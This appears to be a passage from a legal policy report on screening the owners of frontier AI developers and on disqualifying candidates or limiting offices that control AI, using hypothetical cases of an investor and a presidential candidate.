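Other American industries have ownership rules that banks lack. The Atomic Energy Act forbids the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to license a reactor to a company that it knows, or has reason to believe, is under foreign ownership, control or domination. In 2012 a licensing board ruled that the company planning a new reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland was ineligible because the French utility EDF owned all of it. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 kept the bar for most countries but made an exception for owners from India and from countries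 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The commission now judges these applicants case by case, and they can qualify for a reactor licence if it finds no threat to security or public safety.

US broadcasting law limits foreigners to 20% of a company that holds a station licence. The limit for its American parent is 25%, although the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can allow more and has sometimes allowed 100%. The FCC must also approve any transfer of control, and it considers the buyer's character. In 1980 it decided to strip RKO General of three television licences over several kinds of misconduct. A federal appeals court upheld only the loss of the Boston licence, and only because RKO had been dishonest with the FCC.

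Casino regulators put the burden of proof on the applicant. New Jersey requires clear and convincing evidence of good character, honesty and integrity, so unresolved doubts count against the applicant. In 1985 the state refused a licence to Hilton, largely because of its long relationship with a lawyer whom investigators linked to organised crime. Hilton then sold its new Atlantic City casino. To limit delays, New Jersey lets a buyer complete the purchase before the investigation ends, but the buyer must have a trust ready to take over the shares if the regulator finds cause for concern.

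For defence contractors, the government usually prefers to limit a foreign owner's power instead of refusing the owner. A company under foreign control can do classified work only if it adopts safeguards that the Defense Department accepts. Under a proxy agreement, American citizens with security clearances vote the foreign owner's shares. Under a special security agreement, the owner can have representatives on the board, but independent American directors must outnumber them. BAE Systems, a British company, has long run its American subsidiary under such an agreement.

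A similar agreement would have suited Larkfield. The investor could have bought 51% and kept the profits and most of the votes, while approved proxy holders voted on anything that affected the safety committee. Kirshner's demand for the least restrictive measure favors this arrangement, because the investor would lose only its vote on those matters.

### What already reaches AI developers

The United States reviews foreign buyers through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury. The committee can examine any deal that gives a foreigner control of an American business, whatever the percentage. Since a 2018 reform, it can also examine smaller stakes in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets a board seat, access to technical secrets or a say in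 important decisions. A review takes 45 days and a further investigation usually takes another 45, then the president has 15 days to decide. Only the president can block a deal, but the committee can demand conditions first. The government's golden share in U.S. Steel came out of such a review.

The committee considers only national security. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) rank the committee among the less promising existing tools for overseeing frontier AI, though they think it could help indirectly.

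Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 reaches further, because it covers British buyers as well as foreign ones. Anyone who goes above 25% of the shares or votes in a company that does certain kinds of AI work in the UK must get approval first, and a deal completed without it is void. Ministers can also call in smaller stakes for review if they give material influence over the company. The act defines AI work fairly narrowly, as research and development aimed at identifying people, objects or events, at advanced robotics or at cyber security.

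In the European Union, member states make their own decisions about screening investors. A 2019 regulation lets them share information about investors from outside the EU and names AI among the technologies they may consider. In December 2025 negotiators agreed on a replacement that requires every member state to screen such investors in sensitive sectors, including parts of AI. Governments will have 18 months to prepare once it enters into force.

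Merger control applies to buyers of any nationality, but the authorities assess whether a deal would harm competition. Their findings can still help identify who has influence over a company. In March 2025 the British competition authority concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but did not control it.

New York has gone furthest in requiring developers to disclose their owners. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, forbids a large developer to build, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together have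 annual revenue above $500 million. A private company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years, while a publicly traded company must name only those who own at least 50%.

That second threshold will apply to almost nobody. It may not even cover the Anthropic founders' special share, which has no claim on profits. A developer must file again every two years, or sooner if a model changes owners or the information changes materially. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company of this size.

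The act gives the state no power to reject an owner. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the rulemaking authority of the state's Department of Financial Services as broad. The department may consider further reporting requirements, and could perhaps ask listed developers about smaller shareholders. It has experience screening owners because it already approves or rejects the buyers of New York's insurers.

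### Two buyers at Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield is a listed company worth $100 billion that holds sensitive data on millions of users and has a laboratory in London. An American with a clean record and a fund wholly owned by a Gulf government each want to abolish its safety committee. In separate scenarios, each buys 9% of the votes and gets a board seat, then raises the stake to 12% and later to 26%.

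| Stake | American buyer | Gulf fund | An American buying the same stake in a listed US bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | Merger filing and a public statement of plans | The same, and CFIUS may review | Usually no notice |
| 12% | Updated public statement | The same, and CFIUS may review | 60 days' notice, with a background check |
| 26% | New merger filing, and perhaps British approval | The same, and a compulsory CFIUS filing | A further notice, unless the regulator waives it |

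The 9% stake costs about $9 billion, far above the 2026 threshold of $133.9 million for American merger rules. The law exempts purely passive stakes of up to 10%, but a buyer who wants a board seat is not passive. Each buyer must therefore notify the competition authorities and normally wait 30 days. Officials may ask whether the buyer owns one of Larkfield's competitors. To block the purchase, they would have to persuade a court that it might substantially lessen competition, which abolishing a safety committee would not do.

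Both buyers must also file a public statement soon after they pass 5%, disclosing any plans to change the board, the charter or the business. The American would therefore have to reveal the plan to abolish the committee. The Securities and Exchange Commission could sue over a false statement but could not stop a buyer whose statement was true.

CFIUS can review even a 9% stake because the fund would have a board seat and Larkfield holds user data. It could ask who appoints the fund's managers, what technical information they would see and whether they would pass it to their government. The fund does not have to notify the committee unless Larkfield has technology that it would need a licence to export to the fund. But the committee can open a review itself, even after the purchase.

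Raising a stake to 12% changes little at an AI developer, because the buyer's first merger filing normally lets it keep buying up to the next threshold for five years. At a bank, the same increase is the decisive step, and an American buyer would have to supply fingerprints, financial records and plans.

At 26%, both buyers pass the next merger threshold. The fund must now notify CFIUS at least 30 days before completing the purchase, because a foreign government would hold a substantial interest in a company with sensitive data. If the London laboratory does work that the British act covers, both buyers also need approval from British ministers. British officials would then examine whether the American buyer threatened national security, while American officials would review its purchase only for effects on competition.

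Under the RAISE Act, Larkfield's disclosure statement would not list either buyer at any of these stages, though it would list both from the start if Larkfield were still a private company.

### A gap with a few accidental exceptions

No general American rule lets an official reject a domestic buyer for planning to weaken a developer's safety limits. The laws that let officials reject a buyer either apply only to foreigners or protect something else, such as bank deposits or competition. A 2023 executive order required developers to report who owned and possessed their model weights, but it gave the government no power over owners, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

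Rules made for other purposes give some developers partial protection against unsuitable owners. SpaceX, which owns xAI, holds FCC licences for its satellites, so anyone buying control of SpaceX would need the FCC's consent. The FCC could consider the buyer's character, although it is not an obvious body to judge AI safety. A developer cleared for classified work must have people with security clearances in its most senior posts, so a new chairman would have to pass a personal investigation. OpenAI has to tell two state attorneys general about significant changes to its governance.

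Congress could close the gap by copying the bank rules: a notice at 10%, a fixed deadline, a list of criteria and an appeal. This would probably require a new statute. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that government approval of AI models would probably require one too, because courts expect Congress to clearly authorise powers of such importance. The paper does not discuss approval of owners, but the same reasoning applies at least as strongly to it.

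A state could act alone, but with more legal risk. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that let a state official block takeover bids, because the law's burden on interstate commerce outweighed its benefit to Illinois. New York could argue that protecting its residents from catastrophe is a much stronger interest than protecting shareholders, many of whom lived outside Illinois.

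### Naming the person

The US Constitution forbids bills of attainder, laws in which a legislature picks out people and punishes them without a trial. The leading case about barring people from a position is *United States v. Brown* (1965). Congress had made it a crime for Communist Party members to serve as trade union officers, to prevent political strikes. The Supreme Court struck down the law 5–4. It accepted that Congress could keep dangerous people out of union office by describing the conduct or characteristics that made them dangerous. But Congress had to let courts or other tribunals decide who fitted the description, and could not assume that every Communist did.

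In *Brown*, the Court distinguished an earlier law that barred people who worked for securities underwriters from serving as directors or officers of certain banks. That law addressed a conflict of interest that could tempt anyone, and it did not brand a political group as disloyal. In *De Veau v. Braisted* (1960), the Court had upheld a New York law that in effect kept convicted felons out of office in waterfront unions. A rule against owning a stake in both an AI developer and its main competitor would resemble the banking law, and a rule against recent fraud convictions would resemble the waterfront law. A ban on members of a movement that opposes AI regulation would closely resemble the statute in *Brown*.

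A law can name one person and still be valid. In *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977), the Court upheld a statute that took custody of former President Richard Nixon's papers and tapes. The Court asked whether the burden resembled historical punishments, whether the law served a purpose other than punishment, and whether Congress had meant to punish. It called Nixon a "legitimate class of one" because his papers were the ones in immediate danger of destruction. Congress might therefore be able to name one developer whose ownership posed an urgent and unusual danger, but writing general criteria and letting a regulator apply them would be far safer.

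### Fair procedure and forced sales

In 2012 Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the US Navy used for training. President Obama ordered it to sell them on national security grounds. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the government had taken Ralls's property without due process, which entitled the company to know what the government intended, see the unclassified evidence and reply to it. The court did not question the president's judgment about security or require the government to disclose classified information.

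The bank rules already meet this standard fairly comfortably because they provide written reasons, a hearing and an appeal. Mark and Scher think due process would be a negligible obstacle to an approval system for AI models, as long as the law clearly states what a developer is entitled to and when. Screening a buyer before the purchase should be even easier to defend, because the buyer does not yet own the shares. The seller does, however, and could complain about losing the best offer.

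Congress can sometimes force an existing owner to sell. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a 2024 statute that named TikTok and made it unlawful to distribute or maintain the app in the United States unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold control. A company from a "foreign adversary" could keep less than 20%. The Court assumed that the law affected free speech, but found that it served an important interest unrelated to the content of speech, namely keeping China from collecting data on 170 million American users. An appeals court had rejected the claim that the law was a bill of attainder, partly because ByteDance could sell the business and keep the money.

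The president then postponed enforcement for a year. In January 2026 TikTok's American business passed to a joint venture in which ByteDance kept 19.9%.

The decision strongly supports rules against control by hostile states but gives much less support to screening Americans. The Court deferred to Congress on a foreign adversary's likely conduct and stressed that its ruling was narrow. The government could not easily claim that an American buyer was acting for a foreign power. A domestic investor who had published essays against safety rules could also argue that the government was punishing an opinion.

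### Which criteria a court would probably accept

No court has ruled on a suitability test for the owners of an AI developer, so any forecast must rely on these related cases.

A buyer's record is the safest criterion. Courts have accepted criminal convictions as grounds for exclusion, and RKO's case suggests that dishonesty towards a regulator is especially persuasive. For AI, the most relevant conduct would be concealing test results, defying a regulator or filing false safety reports at another company. The statute should specify how old an offence can be and how it bears on running a developer, since tax fraud twenty years ago is weak evidence that someone would release a dangerous model.

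Financial tests should also survive, because they apply to everyone and a regulator can check them. A buyer who has borrowed most of the purchase price may need to release models quickly to repay the debt. Tracing the money also reveals who backs a buyer. If a Gulf government had lent Larkfield's American investor the money in return for access to Larkfield's models, the case would depend on foreign ties.

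Courts are very likely to accept ties to a hostile state as a criterion if the government provides the procedure that Ralls was denied. They would probably accept looser foreign ties as a reason for conditions like those on defence contractors. An investor's ancestry or place of birth would be a poor substitute for evidence of foreign control, and using it against an American citizen would invite a strong discrimination claim.

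Screening buyers by their declared plans is legally harder. Bank buyers already have to disclose their plans, and regulators may refuse a buyer whose plans would endanger the bank. A court would probably let an AI regulator refuse a buyer who planned to dismiss the whole testing staff and had no other way to meet the legal testing requirements. It would be much less likely to let the regulator refuse a buyer for wanting Congress to repeal those requirements. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let a gun-rights group sue a former head of New York's Department of Financial Services, which will administer the RAISE Act. The group accused her of pressing insurers and banks to drop it because of its views.

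Larkfield's investor falls between those two cases. Abolishing the safety committee is a concrete plan, not just an opinion, but it is lawful. A regulator could refuse the purchase on that ground only if Congress had first decided that such committees matter, and then Congress could require every developer to have one.

A guess about a buyer's undeclared intentions would be the weakest ground for rejecting it. A regulator could instead ask every buyer to state its plans for testing, security and access to models, and make the important answers binding conditions of approval. These conditions would place little burden on an honest buyer. If a buyer promised to keep the company's safety committee and then abolished it, the regulator could ask a court to suspend the buyer's votes, and would only have to prove that the buyer had broken its promise.

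## Can the law bar people from public office that controls AI?

People can gain power over AI developers through public office, and screening the companies' owners does not prevent this. The law could stop such a person in three ways. It could bar them from running for an elected office, such as the presidency, though courts are most suspicious of this approach. It could set qualifications for an appointed post, such as the head of an AI commission. Or it could take a power away from an elected office, so that the winner does not acquire that power.

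### Who may run for federal office in the United States

The US Constitution requires a president to be a natural-born citizen who is at least 35 years old and has lived in the country for 14 years. Members of Congress must meet similar age, citizenship and residence requirements. Congress cannot add to these requirements by statute.

The main precedent is *Powell v. McCormack* (1969). Voters in Harlem re-elected Adam Clayton Powell Jr. to the House of Representatives in 1966, but the House refused to seat him after a committee reported that he had misused public money. The Supreme Court held that the House could check only whether Powell met the Constitution's requirements for members, which he did. The House could have seated Powell and then expelled him, but expulsion takes a two-thirds vote.

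States cannot add qualifications for Congress either. Arkansas voters amended their state constitution to bar from the ballot anyone who had served three terms in the House or two in the Senate. In *U.S. Term Limits v. Thornton* (1995), the Court struck this down 5–4 and held that only an amendment to the U.S. Constitution can change the qualifications. Arkansas argued that long-serving members could still win as write-in candidates, but the Court answered that a state may not do indirectly what it cannot do directly. A law that handicapped opponents of AI regulation without barring them would therefore probably fail too.

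Both cases concerned Congress, and the Court has never ruled on a statute that added a qualification for the presidency. But the same reasoning applies, since the Constitution lists the president's qualifications in much the same way. In 2019 a federal judge blocked a California law that would have required presidential candidates to publish their tax returns to appear on the primary ballot. A criminal conviction does not generally disqualify a candidate either. Eugene Debs won more than 900,000 votes from a federal prison in 1920, and Donald Trump won in 2024 after a New York jury convicted him of 34 felonies.

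### Insurrection and impeachment

The Constitution contains two narrow exclusion rules. One is Section 3 of the Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868 to keep former Confederates out of government. It bars people from federal and state office if they swore to support the Constitution as legislators or officials and then engaged in insurrection or helped the country's enemies. Congress can lift the bar by a two-thirds vote of each house.

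In December 2023, the Colorado Supreme Court ordered Trump off the state's primary ballot because of his conduct around the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The US Supreme Court reversed in *Trump v. Anderson* (2024). All nine justices agreed that a state cannot enforce Section 3 against a presidential candidate, partly because different states could reach different conclusions about the same person. Five justices also held that enforcing it against federal candidates requires legislation from Congress. The other four thought the Court did not need to decide that. The Court did not decide whether Trump had engaged in insurrection.

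States can still apply Section 3 to their own officials. In 2022 a New Mexico judge removed a county commissioner who had taken part in the Capitol attack. A federal statute already makes insurrection a crime and bars anyone convicted of it from federal office.

Section 3 could therefore disqualify an official who used a developer's models in an armed attempt to keep power. It would not disqualify a technology executive who had never sworn an official oath, or a president who lawfully removed every constraint.

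Impeachment covers more kinds of misconduct but fewer people. The House can impeach a president, vice president or other civil officer for treason, bribery or "other high crimes and misdemeanors", and the Senate can convict by a two-thirds vote. The Senate may then bar the person from future federal office, which under Senate practice takes only a simple majority. It has barred three people, all judges. In February 2021, 57 senators voted to convict Trump, ten fewer than necessary.

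A president who secretly gave an ally sole access to a developer's models might well have committed an impeachable offence. But conviction would usually require votes from senators of the president's own party, and it could come only after the harm had begun. Congress also cannot impeach a candidate who has never held office.

### Banning a party that might win

European constitutions allow more exclusion, usually of parties. The European Court of Human Rights set out its test for party bans in *Refah Partisi v. Turkey* (2003). Refah, an Islamist party, had come first in Turkey's 1995 election and led a coalition government for about a year. Turkey's Constitutional Court dissolved it in 1998 and barred several of its leaders from party politics for five years.

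Under the European court's test, a party may campaign to change the law, or even the constitution, if its methods are lawful and democratic and the change is compatible with basic democratic principles. To dissolve a party, a state must have plausible evidence of a sufficiently imminent risk to democracy. The leaders' speeches and actions must also be attributable to the party, and together they must clearly show that the party wants an undemocratic society.

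The court unanimously upheld the dissolution. It found that Refah's leaders wanted to introduce sharia and separate legal systems for different religious groups, and that they had not clearly ruled out force. It also stressed that Refah had a real chance of governing alone, and held that a state need not wait until a party starts carrying out its plan. The evidence was the weak point, because the party's official programme contained no such aims and the court had to rely on what its leaders had said, in some cases years earlier.

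Before banning a party, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court also asks whether the party could achieve its aims. In 2017 it found that the National Democratic Party (NPD), a far-right party with a few thousand members, wanted to abolish the free democratic basic order, but it refused a ban because there was no weighty evidence that the party could do so. Népszava's *Berlin megosztott* recounts that the court banned two parties in the 1950s. When it banned the Communist Party in 1956, it did not require any prospect of success.

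Parliament then amended the Basic Law to create a milder penalty for parties like the NPD. The court can now cut off their public funding even if they have no chance of success. In 2024 it did this to the NPD's successor for six years.

Alternative for Germany (AfD) raises the opposite problem. It came second in the 2025 federal election, so it clearly could gain power, but its opponents would have to prove that the whole party opposes the constitutional order. In May 2025 the domestic intelligence service classified it as definitely right-wing extremist. An administrative court in Cologne largely suspended that classification on 26 February 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Bei der Innenministerkonferenz steht ein blauer Elefant im Raum* (2026). News.at's *Gutachten* reports that the court found enough evidence of anti-constitutional activity within the party, but did not find that this activity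 shaped the party as a whole. The main hearing begins on 10 March 2027.

Neither the federal government nor either house of parliament had applied for a ban on the AfD by 6 December 2026. In June, the Society for Civil Rights, a German legal organisation, published a report in which eight lawyers concluded from more than 2,500 pieces of evidence that an application would probably succeed. The Social Democratic justice minister wants a systematic review of the evidence. Thorsten Frei, who leads the Christian Democrats in parliament, opposes an application because a failed one would give the AfD a seal of approval, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Bundesjustizministerin Hubig (SPD) dringt auf Klarheit über AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026). On 8 December, an AfD politician who was three votes short of a majority was due to stand for election as premier of the state of Saxony-Anhalt.

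The two cases illustrate Rijpkema's problem of timing. The court thought the NPD was too weak to ban, but politicians may decide that banning a party as large as the AfD is too risky.

### Excluding a candidate without a conviction

Romania excluded the leading candidate in a presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right critic of NATO, won the first round in November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the election because, according to Radio Romania International's summary of the decision, the whole process had been distorted in his favour. The court cited manipulation on social media and undeclared campaign funding.

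Annulling an election is a ruling on the process and leaves the candidate free to stand again. Georgescu registered for the new election, but the Central Electoral Bureau rejected him on 9 March 2025. According to Stiripesurse, the bureau held that candidates must meet the requirements of the presidential oath, to respect the Constitution and defend democracy, from the moment they register. The Constitutional Court upheld the rejection two days later. In the decision, which Bursa's *CCR* quotes, the court held that election officials check both formal and substantive conditions of eligibility.

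The Romanian court's reasoning resembles van den Bergh's. Verfassungsblog (2025) explains that the court sees the Constitution as a barrier to abolishing democracy and considers the president's duties important enough to limit the right to stand. But turning an oath into an entry requirement gives officials very wide discretion. An oath is a promise about the future, and Georgescu had not yet had a chance to keep or break it as president.

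The authorities had also not published clear proof linking Georgescu to Russian interference by the end of March 2025, according to PISM's *Romanian Political Scene Reacts to Annulled, Rescheduled Presidential Election* (2025). The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, had warned in January that courts should not annul elections on classified intelligence alone.

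Prosecutors have since brought a far more serious case against Georgescu, accusing him of complicity in an attempt to act against the constitutional order. The case began on the night of 7 December 2024, when police stopped cars around Bucharest and found pistols, knives and explosives. *Călin Georgescu, discurs despre credință și libertate la Curtea de Apel București* (Dima, 2026) describes him as under house arrest and on trial with 21 others on 2 December 2026. A conviction would not correct the earlier procedure, because the bureau excluded him before any court had tried these charges.

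### Excluding a candidate after a court ruling

Brazil and France disqualified candidates for specific past conduct. Brazilian courts disqualified former president Jair Bolsonaro twice. In June 2023 the Superior Electoral Court barred him from running until 2030. In the year of his re-election campaign, he had summoned foreign ambassadors and made unfounded attacks on the country's voting machines, which state television broadcast. The court ruled five to two that this was an abuse of his office.

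In September 2025 a panel of Brazil's Supreme Federal Court convicted Jair Bolsonaro of attempting a coup, among other crimes, by four votes to one. It sentenced him to 27 years and three months, and the conviction became final that November, according to Correio Braziliense's *Prisão preventiva de Bolsonaro completa um ano após reviravoltas* (2026). The constitution suspends a prisoner's political rights after a final conviction. Another law extends the exclusion for eight years after the sentence ends, which would keep him out of office until about 2060.

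A new law could reduce Bolsonaro's sentence and bring that date forward to 2055, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Lei da Dosimetria*. By 6 December 2026, a majority of the court had voted to uphold the law, with voting open until 15 December. A judge would still have to recalculate his sentence, which he is serving at home because of poor health. Jovem Pan's *Um ano após prisão, Bolsonaro volta ao hospital* reports that his son Flávio ran for president in his place in October and lost to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva in the second round.

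In March 2025 a Paris court barred the French far-right leader Marine Le Pen from office for five years, with immediate effect, after finding that she had used European Parliament money to pay party staff, an offence unrelated to overthrowing democracy. On 7 July 2026 an appeal court upheld the conviction and sentenced her to a year under electronic monitoring, but shortened the ban to 45 months, 30 of them suspended. She had already served the other 15, so she became eligible for the 2027 presidential election, according to Modern Ghana's *Appeal court upholds Le Pen conviction*.

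Le Pen then appealed to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, which suspended the second judgment. One retired judge argues that this revives the original five-year ban, but the court's chief prosecutor disagrees. Atlantico's *Inéligible ou pas ?* (2026) notes that no previous case settles the point. The Court of Cassation will hear Le Pen's constitutional objections on 16 December 2026 and says it could decide the appeal by early April 2027. But Causeur's *Candidate… sous réserve de la météo judiciaire* points out that the Constitutional Council publishes the final list of candidates on 16 March, so the council may have to rule first.

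A conviction is better evidence than a prediction because a court has tested the facts behind it. But the offence may show little about the danger the person would pose in office. Le Pen's conviction for misusing money is not evidence of whether she would respect a constitutional court, and an honest candidate could still plan to close one.

### Democracy's other boundary

Tom Ginsburg, Aziz Huq and David Landau compare rules that bar people from public office in *Democracy's Other Boundary Problem* (2023). Political theorists have long debated who belongs to the people and may therefore vote. Ginsburg, Huq and Landau also ask who may lead. They find that democratic constitutions commonly exclude some leaders through criminal convictions, impeachment, term limits, party bans and other devices. They consider disqualification a legitimate way to protect democracy, but one that incumbents can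 easily turn against their rivals.

They broadly advise keeping disqualification narrow. They favour rules aimed at individuals whose conduct threatens democracy over bans on whole parties, which also silence members who did nothing wrong. They also want fair procedures, a decision-maker with some independence from the candidate's rivals, and time limits on exclusions.

Brazil's 2023 ruling fits this advice fairly well, since it concerned one person's conduct in an election and expires after eight years. Georgescu's exclusion fits it badly, because officials applied a broad standard within days, in the middle of a campaign. The American rules are narrow enough, but since *Trump v. Anderson* there has been no working procedure for applying Section 3 to federal candidates without a criminal conviction.

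### A candidate against all AI safety law

Suppose a former governor, Marsh, runs for president and promises to abolish all AI safety law. She would repeal the testing statute that binds Larkfield, close the commission that enforces it and oppose any replacement, because she thinks regulation will make the country lose its lead. She has no criminal record and intends to leave office if she loses the next election. No court has ruled on such a candidate, but applying the existing tests would probably give the same result.

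| Test | What would exclude a candidate or party | Result for Marsh |
|---|---|---|
| US qualifications | Failing the requirements of age, citizenship or residence | May run |
| Section 3 | Insurrection after an official oath | May run |
| *Refah* | Undemocratic methods or aims, and an imminent risk | No ground to ban her party |
| Germany | Seeking to abolish the basic order, with some chance of success | No ground to ban her party |
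| Romania | Not respecting the Constitution or not defending democracy | May run, unless officials read the standard very broadly |
| Brazil and France | Certain court rulings, such as a conviction or a finding of electoral abuse | May run |

Courts would treat Marsh's promise as a policy position, partly because a country can be a democracy without a law on frontier AI. Most democracies had none until recently. Her election also would not settle the matter, because she could not repeal the testing statute alone and a later Congress could pass it again.

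*Bond v. Floyd* (1966) would give American courts a further reason. In that case, the Supreme Court unanimously held that Georgia's legislature violated the First Amendment when it refused to seat Julian Bond, a civil rights activist, because of his statements against the Vietnam War. Opposing a war in wartime is at least as provocative as opposing AI safety law.

Supporters of exclusion could object that nobody could take back a catastrophic model released after the repeal. This is a serious argument against voting for Marsh. But candidates also disagree about nuclear weapons and pandemics, and a rule excluding everyone whose policies might cause a catastrophe would leave officials to choose among many of the country's political programmes.

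A court might still block the policy without barring the candidate. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has held that the state must protect people's lives and health, and in 2021 it ordered parliament to set clearer limits on greenhouse gas emissions after 2030. The court could conceivably hold that repealing every AI safety law left people with too little protection. Parliament would then have to keep some minimum level of protection, and Marsh's party could still campaign against it.

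### Facts that would change the answer

The answer could change if Marsh wanted to abolish the laws to stay in power. Suppose investigators find a plan, in her own words, to put police and military AI systems under her personal command and cancel the next election. Her aim would be incompatible with democracy under *Refah*. In Germany, it would be grounds for banning her party if the party shared the plan and had some prospect of carrying it out. Both points would hold even if little or none of the plan concerned AI safety.

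The plan alone would not keep Marsh off an American ballot. Prosecutors could charge her if the plan amounted to a crime, voters could reject her, and Congress could impeach her after she took office. Because Marsh had already sworn an oath as governor, Section 3 would apply to her, but only if the plan became an insurrection.

The result could be different if Marsh had promised Larkfield's investor to close the commission in return for money. A court could then convict her of bribery, which could make her ineligible for office in France or Brazil. In the United States, the federal bribery statute allows a judge to disqualify a convicted person from federal office, but after *Powell* it is doubtful that this could keep anyone from the presidency.

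She could also be kept from office because of how she campaigned. If Larkfield secretly lent her its strongest model to run thousands of fake social media accounts, a court following the Romanian example could annul the election, and Brazil's electoral court could disqualify her for abuse. Either ruling would be based on campaign conduct, so it would apply equally to a candidate who wanted to double the testing commission's budget.

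Finally, the repeal itself might disable elections. "All AI safety law" might include a ban on using AI to remove eligible voters from the rolls. Repealing that ban would not prove that Marsh intended to cheat, since other laws might already prohibit removing eligible voters. But if she also proposed to repeal those laws and give her own office control of the voter rolls, a European court would have good reason to examine the proposals together.

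### Qualifications for appointed office

Congress has much more freedom to restrict who can hold appointed posts. After the government's poor response to Hurricane Katrina, Congress required the head of the federal emergency agency to have relevant knowledge and at least five years of executive experience. President George W. Bush signed the law but objected that it excluded many suitable people. Congress has also long barred recently retired military officers from becoming secretary of defense, although it waived this rule for James Mattis in 2017 and Lloyd Austin in 2021.

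An AI statute could similarly require commissioners to have experience testing models and no financial stake in a developer. If Congress wrote the requirements so narrowly that only one or two people met them, it would in effect take over the president's constitutional power to nominate. Most lawyers accept reasonable qualifications, but the Supreme Court has never said exactly how narrow they may be.

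Qualifications can screen for competence and conflicts of interest, but they do little about loyalty. Marsh could nominate a skilled engineer who owns no shares but agrees with her that the commission should do nothing. The Senate could refuse to confirm that nominee, so its consent is a more useful check here than any required credentials.

### Removal after *Slaughter*

Marsh could also dismiss commissioners who took their work seriously, because *Trump v. Slaughter* overruled the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect such officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that an agency exercises executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases against private parties or sues in federal court. The president can now probably remove members of dozens of agencies with these powers at will.

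On the same day, the Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors in *Trump v. Cook*, citing the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". An AI commission founded in 2027 would have no such tradition, even if Congress modeled it on the Federal Reserve. The three dissenting justices asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule, and the majority's answer provides very little basis for exempting an AI regulator.

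The Congressional Research Service lists several tools that Congress still has, such as requiring a minimum number of members to be present before a commission acts, or a supermajority so that at least one member from the other party must agree. These rules work well against a president who wants to use an agency aggressively, but badly against Marsh, who wants it to stay idle. If a commission needs three members to bring a case, she can prevent it from bringing any by dismissing the members and not nominating replacements.

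Courts would offer limited help against a commission that stopped enforcing its testing standards. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court presumes that judges cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, because agencies must choose how to spend scarce resources. Courts can usually review a decision to repeal a rule, so the commission would have to explain itself if it formally abolished the standards.

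Congress could make inaction block releases by prohibiting the release of any frontier model until the commission approved it by a vote that included both parties. An empty commission couldn't approve anything, so Marsh would need to fill it to get any model released. However, a president with a grudge could leave the seats empty to block every developer. Someone would also still need to enforce the prohibition, and letting state attorneys general sue would help with that.

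Another option is a group of experts that only investigates, testing models that developers supply voluntarily and publishing the results. It would have a better claim to protection because it would not enforce anything against private parties. Congress could also place it in the legislative branch, like the Government Accountability Office, whose head the president cannot dismiss. Marsh could ignore the group's reports, but she could not easily stop voters from reading them.

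### Taking the power out of the office

Even if Marsh may run for president and dismiss the regulators, Congress can still decide how much power over AI the president has. Much of that power comes from ordinary statutes, such as those on export licences and emergency production, which Congress can amend or repeal. Congress cannot remove powers that the Constitution gives the president, such as commanding the armed forces and granting pardons. President Marsh could therefore pardon every developer convicted of a federal crime under the testing statute.

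The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot grant the executive a power and then let one house cancel its use. So if Congress wants a say in whether the president may take over a developer's data centres in an emergency, it should withhold that power until both houses pass a law granting it for that case. Congress could also require a court order, as federal law does for most wiretaps.

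The same method could deal with an owner who wins the presidency. Congress cannot bar Larkfield's investor from running, but it could bar federal agencies from buying AI from any company that a serving president controls. The investor could run and keep the shares, and Larkfield would lose its government contracts only if the investor won. After *Thornton*, Congress would need to show that it meant to prevent self-dealing, not to handicap a candidate.

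Germany has recently used this approach while it debates banning the AfD. The conference of federal and state interior ministers used to decide unanimously, which gave every minister a veto. The conference has changed its rules so that 13 of the 16 state ministers can decide, dpa-AFX reports, now that Saxony-Anhalt could get an AfD interior minister. The federal parliament also passed a bill that would allow limits on sharing intelligence with a state if there are factual indications that sharing would seriously damage overriding security interests. An AfD minister could still take office, but would have no veto and might not receive some intelligence.

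This approach doesn't restrict who can run for office, but it can still cheat voters if politicians use it after they know who has won. In December 2018, after Wisconsin elected a Democratic governor, the outgoing Republican legislature and governor enacted laws that reduced the office's powers. A limit on presidential power over AI would look much fairer if Congress passed it years before an election and applied it to both parties.

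It would also be harder to pass then. According to the Congressional Research Service, Justice Gorsuch warned in *Slaughter* that presidents would probably veto attempts to shrink their regulatory power, so Congress might need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. An outgoing president has less to lose by signing, but by then everyone may know that Marsh will be the next president.

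## Do exclusions work, and who can be trusted to apply them?

A lawful exclusion can still fail. The excluded person may return under another name or send an ally instead, and the officials who apply the rule may use it against honest rivals. Nobody has measured how well exclusions protect a frontier AI developer, so the evidence has to come from exclusions involving political parties, candidates and banks.

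### Interwar Europe

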